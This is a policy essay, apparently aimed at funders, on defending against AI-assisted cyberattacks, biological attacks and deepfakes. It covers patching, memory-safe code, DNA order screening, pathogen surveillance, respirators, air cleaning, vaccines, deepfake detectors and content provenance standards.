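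Faster attacks make a reasonable patching policy inadequate, while the slowest organisations were already exposed most of the time. If a company installs every patch 14 days after its release, it is never exposed when attackers need 30 days to work out an attack, but it is exposed for 13 days when they need only one. Health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors, according to an ARPA-H official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A hospital that slow would be exposed for 490 days instead of 461.

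Users lose some of these days waiting for distributors to release a fix. Linux developers fixed a serious flaw in mid-October 2026, but two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Given how many AI-written patches have failed human review, installing them early seems risky for a hospital without a test system, though reasonable for a company that has one.

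Developers have traditionally kept a flaw secret while preparing a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that secrecy now works less well because AI can build an attack from small public clues. He wants projects to write and release patches faster.

Faster releases mean more work for the people who install them. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to the 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The article suggests starting with the American government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which included only around 200 of the roughly 95,000 published during the year. An organisation with two technicians can handle the shorter list more easily, especially since it won't run most of the affected software.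 But a flaw is added to the list only after somebody has been attacked.

### Installation is the weakest step

Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, employ few security staff and patch late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment eventually favours the defender, but this doesn't help a company that doesn't invest.

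Two attacks in 2017 show that releasing a patch may do little to prevent an attack. Microsoft released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack, which still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and cost more than $4 billion. The credit agency Equifax heard about a critical flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans before anyone noticed at the end of July. Auditors had earlier told Equifax to make a complete inventory of its systems and automate its patching, but it had done neither in time.

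According to Murphy and Stone, neglecting security has often been a sensible gamble because there were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them. AI changes this by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled work and has a one in ten chance of earning $20,000. The expected return is $2,000, which is less than the attack costs. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the firm becomes worth attacking although nothing about it has changed. To deter criminals again, the firm would have to reduce their chance of success to below 2.5%.

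Some people think attackers hold back mainly to avoid provoking governments, in which case cheaper attacks would matter less. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to keep up as the number of attackers grows, and that AI may also make attacks harder to trace. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size is uncertain because their paper is mostly an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how many more small firms criminals now attack.

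AI can help with installing patches too. Operators of power plants and hospitals often run customised equipment and can't easily tell whether a patch will break it. The systems from DARPA's challenge had to test their own patches, and Andrew Carney, who ran the challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that he spends a lot of time discussing this ability with infrastructure operators. But few operators have signed up. Theori, the team that came third, had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Others didn't understand the tools, thought their own staff were good enough or couldn't get permission.

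Another obstacle is that a patch may exist only for the newest version of a program, while a bank, for example, may still run a six-year-old version because upgrading could break other systems. Lightwell, a service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, adapts fixes to the older versions that customers still use. It has repaired over 400 flaws in Java software since June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. This helps customers who can't easily upgrade, but the early ones are large companies such as Goldman Sachs and Visa.

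Installing every update immediately is also risky. In November 2026, an attacker added a program that steals login details to two releases of an official Microsoft software package, so anyone who updated promptly could have installed it. Waiting a day or two to install ordinary updates, while still installing urgent fixes right away, gives others time to notice such tampering.

### Water utilities and hospitals that cannot keep up

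The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, doubts that the poorest operators will ever use AI defences. Its *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) describes a 100-day volunteer project, running until 10 December, to help small or rural providers of services such as water, power and health care. It calls them "cyber-poor", meaning they lack the money, information or incentives to protect themselves.

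The project first advises operators to limit the harm an attack could do. If they can't protect a machine, they should disconnect it from the internet. Staff could practise running the service by hand on a "Day Without Internet". The volunteers are also considering a scheme to help operators replace equipment that can no longer receive patches.

These measures work even if the attacker knows of a software flaw that nobody else has found. A mechanical valve that limits the pressure in a water pipe works regardless of what the software controlling the pump does. But a utility with one technician and 30 pumping stations may rely on remote control to notice a failure at night. If it disconnected the stations, it would have to hire people or accept slower repairs. The project had not published its findings by late November, so there is no evidence yet on how many operators will follow the advice.

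### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers could also reduce the number of patches that anyone needs. In the languages C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it should leave alone, and attackers can sometimes use this to take control. IFP cites an estimate that such memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, refuses code that breaks its rules about memory. (Programmers can switch off some of the rules in marked sections, which then need careful review.)

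The Great Refactor is IFP's proposal to have AI translate 100 million lines of important free software into Rust before 2030. It would cost about $100 million over five years, or $1 a line. A focused research organisation would choose the libraries, translate them, test the results and persuade people to switch to the Rust versions.

IFP estimates that the rewrite would save about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. Avoiding one memory flaw would then save $27,000 on average, so the estimate implies that the rewrite would avoid about 74,000 of them. If attackers exploit only 0.2%, which is roughly the share on the American government's list this year, the saving falls to about $930 million, still nine times the cost of the rewrite. A bigger uncertainty is how many of those flaws AI scanning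 would find and fix anyway.

The proposal's plan for checking the new code is less convincing. If 50 engineers did nothing but review it for five years, each would have to approve about 1,700 lines every working day. That is far too many to read carefully, so most of the checking would have to be automated. A translation is easier to check than a patch, because testers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. But tests cover only some inputs, and a faithful translation also copies any mistakes in the original's logic.

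A cheaper policy is to use safe languages only for new code. Google mostly did this with Android, where the share of vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years. Old code becomes safer as people find its flaws, but slowly. The Linux flaw fixed in October dated from a version released in 2016. It therefore makes sense to translate the old libraries that are most exposed to attackers and have the best tests, and to leave much of the rest as it is.

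Even perfect memory safety would leave other vulnerabilities. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which exposed systems around the world, was in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language. Java programs also depend on underlying software that may not be memory-safe, and in November 2026 developers had to deal with a memory error in that software. IFP accepts that attackers would shift to other methods, including deceiving staff, and that organisations would still have to install the translated libraries.

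Formal verification can rule out more kinds of flaw. Engineers write an exact description of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code matches it. The work has been extremely slow. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines that researchers in Australia verified in 2009, took roughly 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce this effort, and a mistake by the AI matters less than it does in an ordinary patch, because a separate program checks every step of the proof. People still have to make sure that the description is correct and complete, because the proof doesn't cover anything the description omits.

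### Which defenders gain

AI helps most where one organisation controls all five steps. Mozilla can find a flaw in Firefox, repair it and send the new version to users automatically, so Project Glasswing makes people safer even if they have never heard of it. Better models should also let developers like Mozilla catch more flaws before release, so that users don't need to install a fix. Google and Microsoft would pay for much of this work without philanthropic funding.

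Publishing patches can leave people who install them late worse off, at least for a while. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and attackers can find 5% of them, or 50, on their own. Defenders find 600 and publish patches. Attackers can then use about 20 of the remaining 400 flaws against a fully patched machine. If a machine has no patches, they can still use the original 50, plus any of the other 570 published flaws they choose to study. Funding this work is still worthwhile if most people install the patches, but a funder who counts only the flaws found would miss the harm to people who don't.

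AI can write patches for volunteers who maintain free software, but somebody they trust has to check them, and many small teams can't afford the computing that the tools from DARPA's challenge need. Paying experienced reviewers to work through the backlog would help now. Funding another large scan without also funding repairs would mostly make the backlog longer.

For a rural hospital or water utility, the best grant in the next year or two may involve little AI. It could pay for an inventory of the equipment, replacements for machines that no longer get patches, and a technician shared among ten sites. The funder could then measure how many days it takes to get an urgent patch onto nine in ten machines, and check whether the service keeps running when testers switch off the network.

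## Defending against AI-assisted biological attack

The fear about AI in biology is that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. More people could then produce a dangerous pathogen, and a few with scientific training might produce one worse than any found in nature. If it were contagious, it would keep spreading with no further effort from the attacker. People can't avoid breathing while scientists work on a vaccine, whereas a water utility can disconnect its network while technicians repair it.

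### How much AI helps a novice

AI models now do better than experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. Novices who used AI, probably somewhat older models, scored only 28%, so access to a knowledgeable model did not make them nearly as good as the model.

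Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, looked for a similar gap in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus, using a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

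Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

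The trial can't rule out a fairly large effect on the main result. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, so an attacker working alone would have a harder time. But an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and use newer models than the ones tested, which are now more than a year old.

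The participants were also novices, who often can't tell when a model is wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trained biologist would catch more of the errors and might gain much more from the same model. The trial didn't test that, but it matters because the 2001 anthrax letters probably came from someone with access to a biodefence laboratory.

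If bad advice held the novices back, newer models could help them more. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts for the non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. This weakens the explanation that a lack of hands-on skill was the only barrier. It doesn't show how many more novices would succeed, since someone who has never kept cells alive can still fail with good instructions.

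The trial is of limited help to a funder estimating the yearly chance of an attack, because it doesn't measure how many people would attempt one.

Developers did not wait for the trial. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. That is a weaker claim than saying the models do help, and the trial is compatible with it. The result doesn't seem to have reassured the companies' leaders. In June 2026, four months after its publication, the heads of all three AI companies signed an open letter asking the United States to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports. (The request cost them little, because the suppliers would do most of the work.)

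### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is before filling, delaying or refusing it. AI can help someone design a pathogen, but the design does no harm until someone makes the pathogen, and there are far fewer DNA suppliers than people with access to AI.

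A screening program can miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble anything in its database. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by using AI to redesign proteins of concern and running the results through screening software. Thousands of the redesigned versions got through, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The researchers then worked with four DNA suppliers to repair the screening tools, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on the senior author's website. In a second trial, the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous versions, GlobalSpec reports.

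Every redesigned protein in the study existed only as a computer prediction, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The 3% that the tools still missed could include many harmless ones. But the repair dealt with a method that the researchers already knew about. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to the harder problem of recognising a dangerous protein that isn't a version of any known one. The study is a good example of defenders finding a weakness first, but they will have to keep running such tests as design tools improve.

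The law took much longer to change than the software. The US government first published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. A new order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes full effect in October 2027.

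NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the policy works. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by having people try to get dangerous orders past them. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that verified software hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

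The policy covers only buyers who take federal research money, so suppliers with purely private customers don't have to screen and can undercut those that do. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use, and that someone can alter a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could divide purchases among suppliers so that none of them sees anything alarming. Both still support screening. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time and may not get enough money.

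Congress could close the largest gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January by a Republican and a Democrat, would have the Commerce Department write rules for DNA suppliers, and the House has its own bill. Neither can bind suppliers that sell only outside the United States, and about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that foreign companies may adopt American rules anyway to keep their American customers. This seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for small suppliers with a local market.

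Sentinel Bio, a charity that also helped to fund the novice trial, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants policies that keep attackers from working out which suppliers are lax. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those would catch a particular order, an attacker choosing at random would face a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would face almost none. Reporting matters too, because a refused customer could otherwise try another supplier.

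Screening is probably cheap compared with the other defences because software does most of the checking, though people have to investigate the orders it flags. Esvelt expects the new policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. Nobody has measured how many attacks screening has prevented or would prevent, and the number may never be known.

### Detecting an outbreak early

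An ordinary laboratory test looks for a pathogen chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect pathogens nobody was looking for. This makes it largely pathogen-agnostic, unlike BioWatch, which tested for five agents.

IFP proposes an American system in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already collects nasal swabs and aircraft wastewater from thousands of travellers, but is funded only to test them for particular pathogens. IFP would spend $44 million on swabs at 20 airports, $10 million on aircraft wastewater at six, and $26 million on samples from patients whose ordinary tests came back negative. Data analysis and other costs would bring the total to up to $100 million a year, not much more than BioWatch cost in 2015. IFP thinks the CDC could build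 the system in two to three years, with results from swabs in under a day and from wastewater in under two days.

According to IFP's simulations, the swabs would detect a new respiratory pathogen before it had infected 0.015% of air travellers, or about one in 6,700, and wastewater testing would detect it before it had infected 0.04%. These warnings are early, but they would probably come too late to trace every case. If 0.015% of all Americans were infected, that would be about 50,000 people. Testing travellers might detect an outbreak well before that many Americans were infected if it began abroad, but might not if it began in an American city.

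Early warning helps most when an outbreak is growing fast. If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, a warning ten days earlier lets the response begin when there are one-ninth as many new cases. Officials lose this benefit if they spend those ten days arguing about whether the signal is real.

Sewage is full of genetic material that nobody has identified. If a system read two billion fragments a day and wrongly flagged one in ten million, it would produce 200 false leads a day. IFP suggests that AI could check most of these and pass the few alarming ones to a person. This could work, and AI is much better suited to the task than BioWatch's chemistry and filters were. But the designers need to test it on months of ordinary sewage before anyone relies on it.

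Evidence from hospitals is more direct, though narrower. CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, reports on a commercial sequencing test that returns results for brain and spinal cord infections in 48 hours. In seven years of data from the University of California, San Francisco, sequencing identified infections that other methods had missed in 21.8% of cases. The figure comes from a report on the test's launch, and it covers patients who were already seriously ill, whose samples are far easier to interpret than aircraft wastewater.

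### Protective equipment

Masks can protect people on the first day of an outbreak if people already have them. The standard American disposable respirator, the N95, must filter out at least 95% of test particles. Some air leaks in around the edges, so American workplace regulators assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator, such as an N95, cuts the particles the wearer breathes in by 90%.

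Masks achieve much less across a population, mainly because many people wear poor ones or none. During the Covid pandemic, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. Free masks and persistent encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. Most of the masks were surgical ones, which fit loosely. The trial is good evidence that handing out ordinary masks helps a little, but it can't show what good respirators would do in an outbreak frightening enough for nearly everyone to wear them.

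Workers who keep water, power, food and hospitals running have the strongest claim to protective equipment, because everyone else depends on them. Reusable rubber respirators last for years and need only new filters. Buying one for each of 40 million workers, at $30 apiece, would cost $1.2 billion. Manufacturers could fill such an order in a year or two, but not in the first month of a pandemic, when every country would be ordering at once. American officials said in March 2020 that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic.

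The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how people will behave. A respirator in a warehouse doesn't help a power-station operator who has never tried one on, and many people find them hard to wear through an eight-hour shift. A funder could test this quite cheaply by giving respirators to the staff of a few hospitals and utilities, holding an unannounced exercise a year later, and counting how many can find theirs and get a good seal.

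### Cleaner indoor air

Many respiratory infections spread through tiny droplets that build up in indoor air. Ventilation replaces that air with outdoor air, filtration removes the droplets, and ultraviolet light inactivates the germs in them. Older ultraviolet lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely gets past the outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye, so they can treat the air people are breathing.

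Engineers measure the supply of clean air to a room in air changes per hour. If it rises from two room volumes an hour to six, the average concentration of droplets falls by roughly two-thirds. Two ordinary portable filters can do this in a classroom for a few hundred dollars. They do much less for two people talking face to face, because each inhales the other's breath before a filter can clean it.

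Far-ultraviolet light has worked very well in experiments. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that five lamps cut the number in the air by 98%. The evidence from real buildings is more mixed. During a measles epidemic near Philadelphia in 1941, William Wells found that about 13% of susceptible pupils caught the disease in classrooms with older ultraviolet lamps, and about 54% in classrooms without them. Later school trials found much less benefit, apparently because children also infected each other on buses and at home. In 2025 Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues reported that, in a trial in four Australian care homes, there were about 9% fewer respiratory infections while ultraviolet units were running, but the difference could have been due to chance.

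These results are compatible because cleaning the air can remove most of the risk in a room, but people can still catch the disease elsewhere. A trial in a few rooms will therefore understate what cleaning most shared air would achieve. Nobody has cleaned the air of a whole town and measured the effect, and a trial that did so would be expensive but very useful. Researchers also need better evidence on many years of exposure to far-ultraviolet lamps, and on the ozone the lamps produce.

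Some methods of cleaning air take much longer to install than others. A school can plug in portable filters the day they arrive, and volunteers in the Covid pandemic built effective ones from household fans and furnace filters for under $100 each. New ventilation ducts can take years. Air cleaning that is already running when an outbreak starts also works before anyone knows to put on a mask.

### How air cleaning and masks combine

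An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks if each infects fewer than one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each case infects three others. Air cleaning that cuts transmission by 40% brings this down to 1.8, and masks that cut the remainder by 50% bring it to 0.9:

**3 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.9**

A thousand cases would then lead to 900, those to 810, and the outbreak would die out. The table shows how many people would eventually catch the disease in a standard simple model, where everyone mixes freely and nothing else changes.

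| Measures in place | People each case infects | Share of the population eventually infected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 94% |
| Air cleaning only | 1.8 | 73% |
| Masks only | 1.5 | 58% |
| Both | 0.9 | Close to 0% |
| Both, but masks cut transmission by only 40% | 1.08 | 14% |
| Both, but neither works at home, where 30% of infections occur | 1.53 | 60% |

A second defence usually saves fewer people than the first, but here it can save many more. Air cleaning alone spares 21% of the population, and adding masks spares nearly all of the remaining 73%. A funder who valued each measure by what it achieves alone would think both weak and might not fund either.

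The last two rows show how narrow the margin is. The two measures together cut transmission by 70%, when 67% is the least that would stop the outbreak. A 40% cut from air cleaning is also ambitious. It requires, for example, that 60% of infections happen in rooms with cleaned air and that cleaning prevents two-thirds of them. Likewise, masks that give each wearer 90% protection cut transmission by half only if people wear them in about 55% of the situations where they would otherwise catch the disease. (This ignores the benefit to others when an infected person wears one.)

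### Fast vaccines and drugs

Vaccines can end an outbreak that the other defences only hold back, because people can't wear respirators indefinitely. Operation Warp Speed showed that a vaccine can be ready in under a year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, wants to cut this to 100 days after a new pathogen is identified, and asked donors for $3.5 billion to fund its 2022–2026 plan.

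Testing and manufacturing a vaccine now take longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but testing it on people and making hundreds of millions of doses took most of the year. Funding trial networks, factories and prototype vaccines against each family of viruses before an attack will therefore probably save more time than funding better design software, although AI may help with difficult targets.

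Vaccines are far more useful alongside other defences, because even 100 days is a long time in a fast outbreak. If rounds of infection are five days apart, 100 days allows 20 rounds. If each case infected three others and nobody did anything about it, an outbreak of 1,000 cases would sweep through a large country in about two months. If masks and air cleaning held new infections to an average of 0.9 per case, there would be only about 9,000 cases in total by day 100. At an average of 1.2, there would be about 225,000, which is bad but would leave almost everyone uninfected and still able to benefit from a vaccine.

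Nobody has yet produced a vaccine against a new disease in 100 days, and for some pathogens, such as HIV, scientists have failed for decades to produce an effective one. Drugs can treat people who are already ill, but most antivirals work against only one virus or a few related ones. For a disease that doesn't exist yet, companies would also need a buyer such as Project BioShield.

### Which defences depend on the attacker's skill

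Filters and respirators catch droplets by size, regardless of the genes of the virus inside. They protect as well against an engineered virus that nobody has anticipated as against influenza, so an attacker who used AI to design a new virus would gain no advantage against them from its novelty.

Screening, by contrast, depends on recognising what the attacker is trying to buy. AI progress that improves the attacker's designs can also make them harder to recognise, so defenders have to keep updating screening software, as Wittmann's group did. Vaccines fall in between, because scientists can design one after seeing the pathogen, but an unusual pathogen may take them longer.

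A sufficiently unfamiliar pathogen could get past both a supplier's screening software and a hospital's ordinary tests, but air cleaning would work just as well against it. This is a good reason to fund some defences of each kind, even if screening looks like much better value by itself. Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise pathogen-agnostic defences, including protective equipment and indoor air cleaning.

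An attacker's skill still matters against these defences. If each case infected six people instead of three, the masks and air cleaning in the example would reduce that number only to 1.8, and the outbreak would grow. The defences also do little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. But getting past them is harder than making a pathogen that is unfamiliar.

### Whether biology favours the attacker

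The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says one study suggests that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity, and that AI may increase it. It warns that AI research meant to help defenders could make matters worse. A single study is thin support for such a broad claim, but the claim is worth taking seriously because an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, while defenders have to protect everyone. IFP adds that no law of economics or computer science guarantees that defensive abilities will keep up with offensive ones.

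Attackers also face difficulties that this comparison leaves out. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s failed. In the novice trial, only about 6% of participants finished the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory. AI may remove some of these difficulties, but counting what an attacker could theoretically do doesn't measure how often attackers would succeed.

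The balance also depends on what defenders have already bought. Most buildings today have no special air cleaning and most essential workers have no good respirator, so attack understandably looks easier. Air cleaning does badly on Nitze's test of cost at the margin when judged against the first attack, because it costs billions and an attack might cost thousands. But the same filters work against later attacks for little more than the cost of running them. Stockpiles of a particular drug don't have this advantage, because an attacker can choose a pathogen the drug doesn't treat. Offence is probably ahead today, which is a reason to buy defences that work against many different attacks.

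A more practical objection is that these physical defences will come too late. This is true of permanent ventilation in most buildings, because refitting them is likely to take longer than a dangerous AI capability takes to spread. The objection applies less to respirators for essential workers or portable filters in hospitals and care homes, which a government could buy and distribute in about a year if it ordered them before a crisis.

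A half-finished air-cleaning programme also helps, because masks then don't have to cut transmission by as much. In the example, masks alone would have to cut transmission by 67% to stop the outbreak. With half of the air cleaning in place, cutting transmission by 20%, masks would have to cut the remaining transmission by 58%. With all of it in place, they would have to cut the remainder by 44%. A funder can therefore support both fast and slow defences, starting with respirators and portable filters. Each building that gets better ventilation after that makes it a little less important that everybody wears a mask properly.

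## Defending against AI-made deception and persuasion

A phone call in a cloned voice works because the listener believes a particular person is speaking. A chatbot that talks someone out of supporting a policy may be open about being a chatbot, and everything it writes may be true. The first threat is false content that passes as real, and the natural defence is to check where the content came from. Such a check does little against the second threat, content that persuades too well, because labelling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. (This is close to Buterin's line between cyber and information defence, since people readily agree that a voice-cloner is an attacker but often disagree about a persuader.)

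### Why detectors fall behind

A deepfake detector learns from labelled examples to tell real media from fake. In *VIGIL* (2026), for instance, researchers trained one on 20,000 real and 20,000 fake images. During training, the detector adjusts until its answers match the labels, using any difference between the real and fake examples that helps. Some of those differences are traces left by one particular generator, which other generators may not leave. Others, such as differences in compression and resolution, have nothing to do with fakery, yet detectors' scores on one large image benchmark partly reflected them, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

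*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on 2,420 fake videos of people speaking in public, made with seven modern generators. Each detector's score is how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors scored 76% to 94% on an older style of deepfake, but only 44% to 70% on the new videos. People also did badly, recognising 53% of the new fakes and calling 24% of the real videos fake.

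All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, which made the test hard. Shykula's group retrained the best detector on videos from one newer generator, and its score rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators absent from its training data but stayed at 70% on a fourth. Retraining on a different generator's videos barely changed the average score, and a third choice of training videos lowered it. Retraining can help, but nobody seems able to predict which examples will help against the next generator.

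*UniGADD* (2026) reports that its detector stays accurate on generators left out of its training. The developers ran this test themselves, and the excluded generators may resemble those used in training, so a test on generators released later would be more convincing. Detectors have performed poorly on fakes collected from social media. On a 2024 set, open-source detectors lost about half of their usual score, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

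In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that good private detectors might be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Even that would be too low for screening everything people post. If 1% of 10,000 videos are fake, a detector that is right 95% of the time catches 95 fakes and wrongly flags 495 real videos. Young and colleagues also point out that the better a detector gets, the more people trust it when it is wrong. They see detectors mainly as tools for forensic experts, and as the main defence against fakes from open-source models.

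### Signed records of origin

Provenance tools let honest people show where their material came from. The usual standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found. A camera or editing program writes a record, called a manifest, which can give the device, the time, any edits and any use of AI. The camera or program also computes a short code from the file's contents, adds it to the manifest and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later alters the file, its contents no longer match the code.

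Making a fake more realistic doesn't help a forger produce a valid digital signature. The forger would have to steal a key or trick a device into signing. But a valid signature shows only who signed the file and that the signed part hasn't changed, so a file with a valid signature can still have a false caption.

Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip out the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record therefore proves nothing. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a platform could treat missing records as suspicious only if nearly all genuine content carried them.

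The standard also has security flaws. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that they could change the recorded time without detection, and could alter the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Most of these flaws are engineering faults with known repairs, though, which puts the standard in a better position than detectors. The coalition adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in January 2026 but none in its April version.

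### How far cameras and platforms have got

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, and some models from Nikon, Canon, Sony and Google now have it. Apple (2026) announced its own system for the iPhone 18 Pro in September. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that the camera's sensor signs the raw image before any software can alter it. Gregory has campaigned for such a feature for over a decade and calls this the most reliable method so far.

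Even a perfect sensor will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks are designed to detect this. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) claims to distinguish a three-dimensional subject from a flat screen, but it covers only still images.

Platforms are further behind in labelling AI-made media. An early test by The Washington Post, reproduced in part by the AI Incident Database, found that all eight platforms tested stripped the marker from an AI video, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Missing markers were part of the problem, since Meta didn't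 seem to be adding C2PA records to images from its own generator. Results were much better where the markers were good. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

Some provenance measures may soon become mandatory. Young and colleagues describe a California law that requires large platforms to look for provenance records from January 2027 and, where technically feasible, to keep them. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones for sale in the state must offer signing.

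### Watermarks and proof of personhood

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to the pixels or the sound. It can survive an upload that strips the signed record, and it can carry a reference number for finding that record again. Young's group recommends combining the two in this way. Google's SynthID is the best-known watermark, and OpenAI adopted it in 2026.

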